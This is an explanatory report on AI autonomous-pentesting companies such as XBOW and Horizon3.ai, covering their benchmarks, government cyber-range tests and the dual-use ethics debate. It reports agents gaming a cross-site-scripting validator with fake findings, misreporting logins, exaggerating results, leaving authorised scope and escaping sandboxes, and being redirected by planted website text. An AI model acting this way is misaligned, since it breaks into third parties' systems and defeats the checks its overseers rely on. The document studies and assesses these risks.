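# AI offensive-security startups and the dual-use debate over autonomous pentesting

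## What is autonomous pentesting, and which companies sell it?

A penetration test, or pentest, is an attack on a computer system, made with the owner's permission, to find flaws and prove they are real. Companies buy these tests so they can fix the flaws before criminals find them. Until recently, people did most of this work and used software for the repetitive parts. In autonomous pentesting, an AI agent (a language model with tools, instructions and memory) chooses and carries out the steps itself. Several companies now sell this, and the best known is XBOW, based in Seattle. They present it as a defensive product. Critics reply that the same agent can also break into systems without permission, which makes the technology dual-use (useful for both protection and attack).

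A tester has to produce an exploit, a working method of using a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. Before the test, the owner and tester agree on a scope, meaning the systems and methods that the owner has authorised. A retailer might allow attacks on its website but rule out the payment company's servers behind it, along with anything likely to knock the site offline. Whether the test is legal depends largely on that agreement, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act make access without authorisation a crime. A request that is routine work inside the scope can be an offence when sent to a server outside it.

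A bug bounty programme gives outsiders standing permission to test an organisation's systems and pays them for reporting flaws, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Each programme has its own scope rules, written in prose for people, and software can misread them. XBOW used language models and some manual work to extract these rules when it entered its agent in HackerOne's programmes, where the agent reached the top of the US ranking in 2025. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, one programme still removed it for breaking a ban on automatic scanners.

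### Scanners and agents

Automated security testing is much older than language models. A vulnerability scanner probes a target for known flaws and lists every response that fits a pattern. It does badly with anything its makers did not foresee. *The Growth of Vulnerability Management* (VanTyler, 2026), an article friendly to the vendors, gives the example of an unusual login page, where a scanner generally stops and an AI agent looks for a way around. Scanners also flag many flaws that no attacker could use. Hadrian, an Amsterdam company that sells an alternative, puts the share that attackers could use at 0.47%, according to *Amsterdam’s Hadrian raises $40M for AI-powered offensive security* (Stanciuc, 2026).

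An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it a goal and a set of tools. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output before writing the next command. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, described one such run against a large financial institution in *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, which is an investor in XBOW. The agent crawled a web application and found source code that used an insecure method to sign requests to a second server. It used this weakness to get into that server but found nothing interesting there. It then returned to the application, found another address and tried the same attack, which failed because a parameter was missing. The agent found candidates for the parameter in more source code and tried them all until one worked, and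 an address meant for serving PDF files would then also serve a file of passwords.

None of those steps is especially clever. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, written by the security firm TrustedSec in November 2026, attributes the success of such frameworks to persistence and the number of attempts, with no need for novel exploits.

The term "AI pentesting" also covers less autonomous products. XBOW's *AI Pentesting Hub* acknowledges that the term has no settled definition, and that sellers apply it to scanners with a language model added and to human-led services with some AI help.

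### How XBOW's system runs a test

The customer names a target and can add documentation, passwords or source code. A test is called white-box if the system has access to the source code and black-box if it doesn't. The system first maps the application's pages, its endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) and the parameters each endpoint takes. XBOW reports that in one engagement its system mapped 530 endpoints, where the customer's team had expected 15 to 30.

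A coordinator then sets priorities and sends out agents, each with one narrow goal, such as reading a file that the server should keep private. The agents use some of the same tools as human testers. XBOW's *Core Components of an AI Pentesting Framework* (2026) mentions sqlmap, a free program for attacking databases through web pages. The company had to build other tools because a language model has trouble using a browser made for people, as de Moor and Ziegler (2025) explain in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. Agents running GPT-5 took a median of 17 turns of the loop to build an exploit.

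XBOW uses many agents rather than one. Ziegler (2026) explains in *AI for Pentesting* that a tester has to cover everything the customer exposes, whereas an attacker needs only one way in and can move on to another victim if the attempt fails. A single agent that works for a long time also collects wrong assumptions and builds on them, so XBOW keeps its agents short-lived and leaves the overall picture to the coordinator. It counts an area as covered only after at least four agents have examined it, because a model given the same task twice may return different results. Much of this system exists to make testing thorough, and an intruder could do without it.

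Other parts of the system restrain the agents. De Moor compared an early version to an over-excited teenager who gets into a database and proposes deleting a table to show that they can. *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* (Ciccone, 2026) describes the current controls. A second model checks every step for safety, and the system backs off if the target slows down. To prove a suspected database flaw, an agent makes the database pause, without copying or changing any data. The customer sets the scope, intensity and permitted hours.

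A person still has to choose the target, and XBOW's staff reviewed each report before it went to HackerOne, as the platform's rules required. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, called the workflow "autonomous within the scope you set for it" in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, which seems about right.

### Proving that a flaw is real

Before XBOW reports a flaw, a separate check called a validator tests whether it can really be exploited. One flaw a validator can test for is cross-site scripting, which occurs when a site puts text from a request into a page without making it harmless. An attacker can hide a script in a link to the site, and the browser of anyone who opens the link will run the script as if it were part of the site. The script can then act in the victim's name.

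XBOW's agent found a flaw of this kind in GlobalProtect, a web portal for remote access made by Palo Alto Networks. By XBOW's account, the agent searched the portal for hidden parameters and script files and failed several times before it noticed an endpoint that took in structured data and sent it back to the visitor. Its first probes there found little, but another set of parameters looked more promising, and after several scripts failed, one ran. After Palo Alto Networks fixed the flaw, the agent found a way around the fix.

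XBOW uses ordinary code to confirm that a script ran, without relying on the judgment of a person or the AI model. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who builds agents at XBOW, described the procedure in his 2025 conference talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*. The agent supplies a web address, and an automated browser opens it. The code then confirms that the script ran by checking that a dialog box appears with an expected message and belongs to the target's own site.

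Dolan-Gavitt has a program decide whether a reported flaw is real because flaws are rare compared with the number of places an agent looks. Even a model that judged each place with 99% accuracy could produce mostly false alarms. The same happens with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, the test detects 99 of the 100 who have the disease but wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 who don't, so only about 1% of positive results are correct. Letting the model run commands to check its own work does not solve the problem. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent made a quoting mistake, read the password file on its own machine and took it for the target's.

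False alarms waste the time of whoever receives them. Elastic, a software company with a bug bounty programme, estimates that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes deciding whether the flaw in a typical report is real and how serious it is. HackerOne's *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* describes a growing number of invented flaws that are hard to tell from genuine ones.

The evidence required depends on the flaw. For SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, the validator requires two requests, one that makes the database wait one second and another that makes it wait five. It then sends both and measures the difference in response time. If the owner cooperates, testers can plant a long random string somewhere no outsider should be able to reach, and an agent proves it gained access by returning the string.

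The browser check was easier to fool than the check for a random string, which is hard to fake. An early version didn't check the type of address it received, and an agent submitted one that makes any browser run a script, even if the target has no flaw. After XBOW moved to GPT-5, de Moor and Ziegler found that the cross-site scripting validator still passed some false findings.

Some flaws have no mechanical test. For example, whether one customer should be able to open another's invoice depends on what the business intended. Ciccone acknowledges that for complex cases of this sort, XBOW compares the finding with a generated threat model, which describes what an attacker should not be able to do. The "zero false positives" in the title of Dolan-Gavitt's talk is therefore best read as a goal for flaws that have a mechanical test. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged that models might learn to verify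 their own findings.

### The companies

De Moor was a computer science professor at Oxford, sold the code-analysis company Semmle to GitHub and created GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, before founding XBOW in January 2024. XBOW (2026) announced that it had raised $120 million in March 2026 at a valuation above $1 billion. That brought its total funding to $237 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $120M at $1B+ Valuation*. In May it raised another $35 million from investors including Samsung Ventures and Nvidia's venture arm, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Samsung Ventures as Investor in $35 Million Series C Funding*.

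XBOW tests web applications and APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. It counts more than 200 security teams as customers, including Moderna's. XBOW runs on other companies' models. It has used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5, had early access to Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and sends each task to whichever model currently does it best. De Moor says most of the "magic" is in what XBOW adds, but every improvement in those models also improves the product, and much of the raw ability is for sale elsewhere. XBOW's recent announcements include a launch in South Korea and a feature that lets customers generate their own reports.

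Horizon3.ai is older and has the higher valuation. It raised $250 million in August 2026 at a valuation of more than $2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Horizon3.ai raises $250M at $2B-plus valuation for autonomous pentesting* (2026). Its product, NodeZero, attacks the customer's live network and combines weak passwords, misconfigurations and gaps in access control into a route an intruder could follow. The company says more than 6,500 organisations use it, including the US National Security Agency. Hadrian starts from outside the customer's network. One of its products maps whatever a company exposes to the internet and uses agents to work out which flaws are real. Another runs pentests on request. Hadrian's clients include TotalEnergies and NBCUniversal, and it raised $40 million in October 2026. Neither company's funding coverage identifies a model supplier.

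Established firms have also entered the market. Bugcrowd, which sells access to human hackers, launched an agent for external web applications and APIs in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026) reports that the agent runs on frontier models with a layer of Bugcrowd's own skills. In December 2025, Amazon previewed AWS Security Agent, which offers its cloud customers pentests on demand. New startups are still entering the market too. Armadin, founded by Kevin Mandia of the security firm Mandiant, had raised $189.9 million by March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech. SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* describes a far smaller startup.

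### The case for continuous testing

These companies all make roughly the same pitch, that manual pentesting can't keep up with changes to software. De Moor told Sequoia Capital that a manual pentest costs about $18,000, so firms commission one or two a year, while their software changes all the time. XBOW's website puts it as "New code ships weekly. Tests ran yearly." Bugcrowd adds that manual testers reach only the most valuable systems, leaving the rest to scanners. De Moor thinks AI coding tools widen the gap, because people who know little about security can now produce a lot of software.

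XBOW also argues that a shortage of skilled people used to limit how many systems criminals could probe, and that AI has removed this limit. As evidence of the threat, Stanciuc points to a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described criminals and state-linked groups using its Claude models to run attacks and look for unknown flaws. The argument from cost and frequency would hold even if no attacker had ever used AI, but the argument from attackers holds only if the agents are good at breaking in, which is the first thing critics question.

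The savings from automated testing are less clear than vendors suggest. In 2025 de Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW's bounty earnings did not cover the cost of running the agent, which he called "quite compute intensive and not cheap". He has also suggested charging customers by the hour of attack, so a more thorough test would cost more, as it does with human testers. Hadrian says its customers get five times the return of manual testing, but that is the company's own figure. Bugcrowd, which sells both kinds of test, still recommends human testers for business-logic flaws and long chains of exploits.

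## What do XBOW's results show about how well such agents hack?

XBOW first measured its agent against people in August 2024. It had pentesting firms write 104 new challenges, each hiding a string of text that a tester could retrieve only by exploiting a flaw. Because the challenges were new, the answers could not be on the web or in a model's training data. XBOW then hired five professional testers, from a junior to a principal with more than 20 years' experience, and gave them 40 hours to solve as many as they could. De Moor (2024) reports in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* that the agent and the principal tester, Federico Muttis, each solved 85%. The tester one grade below Muttis solved 59%, and the five people together solved 87.5%.

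The agent needed only 28 minutes, but this difference in speed makes their skill harder to compare. The testers had 40 hours for 104 challenges, or about 23 minutes for each, and might have solved more with more time. The agent beat every tester on the easy and medium challenges, but Muttis still beat it on the hardest ones. Because every challenge contained a deliberate flaw, the test could not show how often the agent would report a flaw in a system that had none.

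### The HackerOne campaign

XBOW next gave its agent the source code of open-source web applications and had it look for zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Outsiders asked how the agent would do against live systems without the code, so XBOW entered it on HackerOne. In *XBOW on HackerOne*, published in August 2025, Waisman (2025) reported that the agent had reached the top of the US ranking in June and come first worldwide for the second quarter. Waisman also announced that XBOW would stop competing for rank. Waisman considered the question of whether an AI could match human hackers "decisively answered" and thought the agent would do more good testing software before its release.

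HackerOne ranks researchers by points earned mainly when a programme accepts a report. XBOW had no backlog of untriaged reports from earlier quarters, so it was surprised to come first, which implies that a report counts in the quarter when it is accepted. A system that reports hundreds of ordinary flaws can do very well under these rules. The ranking does not reflect the flaws a researcher missed, which matter a great deal to someone paying for a pentest.

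XBOW published the outcomes of its nearly 1,060 reports when it announced the US result:

| Outcome | Reports | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The programme closed the report as dealt with |
| Triaged | 303 | The programme accepted the flaw but had not resolved it |
| New or pending | 158 | The programme had not decided (33 new, 125 pending) |
| Duplicate | 208 | The programme already knew of the flaw |
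| Informative | 209 | The programme saw nothing it needed to act on |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report did not count; XBOW's own staff withdrew most of these |

Resolved and triaged reports make up about 41% of the total. The same post says programme owners confirmed "every submission" as a real security issue, which can't be right because 158 reports were still pending and 245 were informative or not applicable.

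The 41% figure makes the agent look a little worse than it is, though. Programmes accepted about half of the reports they had decided on, and roughly another quarter were duplicates, which usually describe real flaws that someone else reported first. XBOW also says that many of the reports marked informative concerned flaws that a programme's rules excluded, such as those in third-party software. This suggests that most of the decided reports described something real and about half were new and useful to the recipient. Most of the triaged reports came from vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but generally don't pay for them.

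XBOW's severity figures are harder to interpret. XBOW says programme owners rated 54 of its findings critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low over 90 days. About a third of these 885 ratings were high or critical. But programmes had accepted only 433 reports in all, so more than half of the ratings must be for reports they had not accepted. The number of confirmed critical flaws could therefore be well below 54.

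NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports 285 vulnerabilities but doesn't define the figure or give the period it covers. The figure matches none of XBOW's counts, alone or in any obvious combination, and what NYU and XBOW have published is not enough to reconcile them.

People also did more of the work in the campaign than "fully autonomous" suggests. HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of possible targets, too many for XBOW to attack them all. XBOW's staff built software that scored each site on signals such as login forms, firewalls, the number of endpoints and the underlying technology, and grouped near-identical sites so the agent would not waste effort on duplicates. They also concentrated on certain classes of flaw. Staff reviewed the agent's findings before submission, and XBOW has not published how many they rejected, so the agent's own accuracy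 can't be worked out from the acceptance rate.

### People and agents on the same network

A better comparison gives people and agents the same live systems and counts everyone's mistakes. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, using a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They built their own agent, ARTEMIS, and did not test XBOW's. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor sends out sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submission. The team came from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI, and an unrestricted gift from OpenAI funded part of the work.

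Ten professionals took part for $2,000 each. They used the same kind of virtual machine as the agents and had up to ten hours of active work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten. The score added up the technical difficulty and severity of each valid flaw, with more credit for exploiting a flaw than for confirming it.

One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, with 95.2 points against 111.4 for the best human tester. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. A second version, running only on GPT-5, beat five of the ten people, but just six of its 11 findings were valid. Eight of the ten people submitted no false findings.

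Some of the false reports came from simple misreadings. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server returned "200 OK", but the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once. ARTEMIS's difficulty with graphical interfaces also made it miss a serious flaw that gave control of Windows machines through one, which 80% of the human testers found. But working without a browser helped it exploit an old server with outdated encryption. The human testers gave up when modern browsers refused to load the server, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line.

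Lin and colleagues also gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. The agent then found each flaw at least once. They concluded that it could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising where to look, and it tended to submit the first thing it noticed and move on.

The study's best-known figure, $18 an hour for the agent against $60 for a professional, is for the weaker version of the agent. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, only slightly less than a professional.

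There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the study's ranking. Most pentests last one or two weeks, and ten hours may favour whoever starts fastest. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The best human tester had studied the network from outside before the test began. The sample of ten people and one run of each agent was too small for statistical tests. I would still put more weight on this study than on the HackerOne ranking, because the study counted false reports and gave everyone the same targets.

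### How much of the skill belongs to the model?

XBOW sells a harness around models that other companies make, and in August 2025 de Moor and Ziegler argued that the harness adds a great deal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5 about as good at hacking as its predecessor o3, and the model could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. But inside XBOW's system, GPT-5 roughly doubled the agent's performance.

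The doubling, however, comes from comparing GPT-5 with a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini in the same harness. With GPT-5, the pass rate on XBOW's internal test set rose from 55% to 79%, and the agent broke into nearly twice as many live HackerOne targets in the same time. Because only the model changed, these numbers measure the model's contribution. The evidence for the harness's contribution is the contrast with OpenAI's modest rating of GPT-5, which came from different tests. XBOW did not publish results for GPT-5 on its own test set without the harness, which would have shown how much the harness added.

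The university study comes closer, because Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in several harnesses on one network:

| Harness | Model | Score | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Several models for the supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents | 95.2 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 53.2 | 55% |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | GPT-5 | 38.6 | 57% |
| CyAgent (a research agent) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 57% |
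| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 19.4 | 80% |

With GPT-5 as the model, scores ranged from 19.4 to 53.2 depending on the harness. Changing the models inside the ARTEMIS harness raised its score from 53.2 to 95.2. Both effects are large, but single runs aren't enough to show which is larger. Some harnesses made no progress. Claude Code, for example, refused the task, though ARTEMIS ran one of the same models without a refusal.

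The harness mattered much less on short problems. On Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap the researchers put down to chance. A harness adds no security knowledge to the model, so this result makes sense if it mainly helps an agent keep track of a long job with many targets.

### XBOW's tests of newer models

The models have improved a lot since then. XBOW now tests them on open-source applications with known flaws. It freezes each application at the vulnerable version, runs its agents against it and records the share of known flaws they miss. GPT-5 missed 40%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10% (Ziegler, 2026, *GPT-5.5*). GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. When GPT-5.5 had the code, it did so well that Ziegler called the white-box version of the test dead.

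A miss rate is the right measure for a pentest, but this one counts only flaws that somebody had already found, so it leaves out any that neither people nor agents have noticed. Descriptions of old flaws may also be in a model's training data, a problem XBOW avoided in 2024 by commissioning new challenges. The fall from 40% to 10% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, though I would not expect an agent to find exactly 90% of the flaws in a customer's own software.

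In May 2026 XBOW published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had invited it to test early. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both had the source code. If the test cases were the same as in April, its black-box miss rate was about 10%, level with GPT-5.5's. The model was exceptionally good at reading code and at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

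Mythos Preview was less good at proving that a flaw could be exploited, and it tended to exaggerate the practical importance of what it found. XBOW also asked models to judge whether borderline scripts were safe to run against a customer's site. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5, although XBOW had tuned the instructions for Haiku. Mythos Preview often followed the safety rules literally and missed their purpose. So a model better at finding flaws can be worse at judging what it can safely do to a customer's system.

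I was surprised that taking away access to the running site hurt performance more than taking away the code, since every flaw in this test set is visible in the code. Ziegler concludes that models need something like XBOW to interact safely with live systems. That is also XBOW's sales pitch, so SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* was generous in calling the evaluation independent. XBOW can use any of the models, so it has no obvious stake in which one wins, but it benefits from the finding that a model alone isn't enough. Three weeks later, Ford (2026) announced in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* that GPT-5.5 had become part of the product.

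Other users also got false findings, which gives some support to the point about validation. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with Mythos and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual five to ten a month, but that about 30% of what the models flagged was wrong. That error rate fell as the company taught the models about its own systems. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source program Curl, reported that Mythos found one low-severity bug and raised several false alarms.

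Anthropic planned to charge five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its Opus models, and XBOW found that a cheaper model given more time could often do better for the same money. By the summer of 2026, this was true of more of the market. XBOW's tests between January and July included GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Six months earlier, such models would "just get lost" on long tasks, Albert Ziegler said in CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. Now a user can run them many times and sometimes outperform a frontier model.

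In October 2026, XBOW's researchers used a publicly available OpenAI model to build an attack on the Chrome browser in six days. The attack combined three flaws and let the attacker run code on Windows, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). Google has fixed all three. The result is evidence of what experts can do with a current model, but little evidence of how well the agent hacks alone.

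### The UK government's hardest test

The best evidence about models working alone comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models on whole simulated networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a way in.

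AISI then spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted attack route. Each model started on a machine with network access but no passwords, and had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password for the research systems. AISI gave it that goal and no further help.

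*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 a run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. This goes well beyond the persistence with familiar methods that TrustedSec described.

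The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the publicly available versions. A mistake in the router's settings let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could skip breaking into its outer machines. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had also switched off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and that no security team was there to notice the attack and respond. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems. AISI still regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness or a larger budget might improve it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

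Irregular, a company that tests models with OpenAI's cooperation, found less complete success on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at the three lower levels.

Zero Energy also differed from a pentest in that a model passed by finding one way to one password and was not penalized for wrong guesses or overlooked flaws. XBOW's customers want a complete list of flaws, with few false alarms and no damage, none of which AISI measured. But an intruder needs roughly what AISI measured, plus the ability to get past defenders who are watching.

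## Is an autonomous pentester a defensive product or an attack tool?

Vendors advertise that their agents prove a flaw is real by exploiting it, and the case against calling these products defensive starts there. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) treats this as what separates a pentest from a vulnerability scan. XBOW lets customers choose how far the exploitation goes. Its customer guide, *Run assessment*, describes a "Permissive" setting that allows changes lasting beyond the test, such as altered application settings, but still prohibits the agent from deleting or updating database records.

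None of the agent's technical steps depends on the system owner's consent. If a crafted request makes a server return its password file, it works for a tester or a thief. An agent that breaks into a customer's system could therefore be used to attack a stranger's, so critics conclude that "defensive" describes the customer and not the capability. *When AI Becomes the Attacker*, by the security company Resecurity, comes close to this view. It calls XBOW "by definition, a capable adversary tool" because XBOW's agent can chain 48 steps to take data from a live target, and adds that someone could use the same system on targets whose owners never agreed to a test.

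Resecurity criticises XBOW by name, but it describes possible misuse and reports no actual case. It also counts all of XBOW's HackerOne reports as real vulnerabilities, although programmes had accepted fewer than half of them. Other critics worry about the technology in general. In Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron mention XBOW's HackerOne result alongside criminal attacks that used AI, but they do not criticise the company, and they expect defenders to benefit too. Happe and colleagues mention XBOW only as an example of what commercial agents can do.

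So far, the argument also applies to a human pentester, who could break into a stranger's system, and to sqlmap, which anyone can download. Few people would conclude that human pentesting isn't defensive work, so critics need to show that AI agents differ from older tools in a way that matters.

### Are agents different from older tools?

Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien, who build pentesting agents themselves, and a third co-author argue that people could list everything an older tool might do, that its settings limited what it affected, and that using it took training. They say agents loosen all of these limits at once.

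A language model may act differently on each run and may invent a reason for an action after taking it, which makes it hard to review an agent beforehand or explain an accident afterwards. Users can also replace the model after the tool's release, which the developer cannot control. Happe and Cito's own agent, cochise, became 16 to 25 times more successful with newer models.

An agent's effects are also harder to contain than those of a single exploit. Someone who writes an exploit for one flaw can warn the software's maker and wait for a fix before publishing, but an agent's developer has no particular company to warn. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students how to pentest. An outsider might also redirect the agent, for instance by putting text on a website that instructs any agent reading it to attack another site.

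Agents also let people who could never have written an exploit ask a model for one and pay per use. These users skip the long training in which earlier testers learned both their trade and its professional ethics.

Happe and colleagues acknowledge that each of these problems has precedents. Fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input, find flaws nobody can predict, but they need a defender's infrastructure, and their findings do nothing on their own. A network scanner such as Nessus can cause a catastrophe if it scans the fragile machines in a power plant, but few people can reach those machines. Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, gave many more people access to working attacks, but its modules are curated and the operator picks the targets. In each case, the remaining limits made up for the missing one. Happe and colleagues know of no earlier class of attack tool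 that lacked all of these limits.

Their analysis applies better to an agent that attackers can get for free and run on their own computers than to XBOW. A company that hosts its agent decides who gets an account and what the agent can reach, so it can restore the limits on who uses the agent and what it affects, although the agent's behaviour is still unpredictable.

Hosting also affects who is to blame when something goes wrong. Happe and colleagues imagine a tool-maker whose safeguards work until someone installs a more capable model that gets around them. They doubt that anyone could fairly blame the maker for a failure it could not have foreseen. XBOW would find it harder to use this defence because it chooses and tests the models itself.

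Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain in the short term because attacking costs much less than defending. A model can write a plausible but false bug report in seconds, and an expert may need hours to reject it. They also cite research that put the attacker's costs at about a thousandth of the defender's for malicious bug reports that could lead to new flaws in the software. In the longer run, they think defensive AI may restore the balance, and agents could bring testing to organisations that can't afford it today. This forecast is plausible, but both examples concern the burden on people who handle bug reports, and neither measures how many more break-ins agents will cause.

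Researchers who build attack agents have usually justified them by arguing that they will help defenders. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 15 prototypes and found that the papers on 13 of them mentioned ethics. Sixty percent of the papers argued that the work helps defenders prepare, and only one mentioned an ethics board. Three claimed that their prototype was too weak for real attacks, though one of those prototypes had fully completed multistage attacks in five of ten test networks.

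Happe and Cito leaned towards releasing such tools, as the security industry has long done, and preferred to manage the risk by keeping people in control. A year later, they and Wachter wrote that newer models had weakened the claim that research prototypes were too limited to be misused.

### What do the vendors check?

A vendor that hosts its agent can reply that customers never get a copy of it. The vendor can also require proof that the customer owns the target, block any activity outside the scope of the test, and keep logs.

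According to XBOW's *Scope configuration*, the system blocks any domain the customer has not listed. It does this at the network level, so the block doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Customers can let the agent attack a domain or only visit it, and the visit-only setting is useful for a login service that another company runs. They can't change these rules once the test starts. XBOW does not enforce a separate list of features that deserve less attention, and it warns that the agent may still touch them.

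However, the customer writes the scope and can add more domains by typing them in. XBOW's setup guides describe no technical proof that the customer owns those domains. The *Enterprise quick start* asks customers to create a test account, let XBOW through the firewall and switch off the CAPTCHA for that account, which would be hard for an outsider. But customers confirm the firewall and CAPTCHA settings by ticking boxes, and they can choose a test that needs no login. XBOW may check customers earlier, since its *Lightspeed quick start* sends them to the sales team for an account.

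XBOW's *Terms and Conditions* require customers to obey the law and make them responsible for all use of their accounts. XBOW can use the activity logs it collects to investigate abuse, and may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is using the service illegally. No clause deals specifically with the right to test a target.

Horizon3.ai also relies on the customer's word when setting up a test. Its guide *Authorize Assets* tells customers to select only the domains and addresses they may legally attack, and holds them responsible for the choice. By default, the system drops a domain if its address has changed since the customer's assets were mapped, which lowers the risk of attacking somebody else's machine. According to *Start an External Pentest*, the customer must tick a box claiming legal authority before the test.

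The same Horizon3.ai guide describes an option that lets the agent go beyond the original scope. NodeZero can break into one machine and tunnel through it to others, as an intruder would. The customer can list networks to include or exclude, so they still authorize the wider test, but they do so before knowing which machines the agent will reach.

Other vendors ask for more. AWS's *Enable penetration test* requires customers to verify ownership of every target domain, for example by placing a file with a secret token on the web server. AWS has a bypass for customers who have permission to test but can't complete this check. Aikido's *Domain Verification* calls for similar proof "to prevent abuse".

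The vendors are right that a hosted agent can be much harder to misuse than a downloaded one, though XBOW and Horizon3.ai could do more to show it. But the controls are part of the service, and someone who stole or rebuilt the agent could leave them out. Happe and colleagues similarly point out that having a person approve each attack prevents accidents but doesn't stop a criminal, who would approve the attack. XBOW's safety model and health checks protect a target from damage but don't establish whether the customer had any right to test it.

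Calling an autonomous pentester defensive because it has an authorised scope also assumes that it will stay within that scope. In tests that became public in July 2026, AI agents left their authorised scope and broke into other organisations' systems. XBOW's network block should be safer than a written instruction to the model, but the agents in those tests had also escaped from sandboxes meant to contain them. If a pentesting agent did the same, the owner of the system it broke into would be the victim of an attack, even if the customer was honest.

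### How much would an attacker gain?

XBOW argues that testers and intruders have different jobs, since an intruder needs only one way in and a tester has to cover everything. Ciccone acknowledges that a frontier model alone might be enough for an attacker, but warns defenders that models tend to stop after one promising result.

Ciccone's distinction explains why XBOW built the product as it did and gives customers a reason to buy more than a bare model, but the agent is still suitable for attack. An intruder has little use for an audit trail or a retest of last month's fixes, but needs only one way in, and a system that finds most of them will find at least one.

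Defenders have some advantages too. In *Next-Gen Pentesting*, Aubakirova (2025) argues on behalf of the venture capital firm a16z that only defenders have "full visibility into their own systems". The firm had not invested in AI pentesting but said it would love to. XBOW's tests only partly support the claim, because its agents' performance fell more without access to the running site than without the source code. Outsiders can often reach the site, and if the software is open source, they can also read the code.

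Another reply is that attackers can already use general models, so a pentesting product gives them little extra help. Happe's 2025 study endorses an older form of this argument, that restricting security tools may do more harm than good because criminals can get equivalent tools elsewhere. But the harness also affects performance, as GPT-5's uneven scores on the university network showed, and a good one could help an attacker a lot on a long job.

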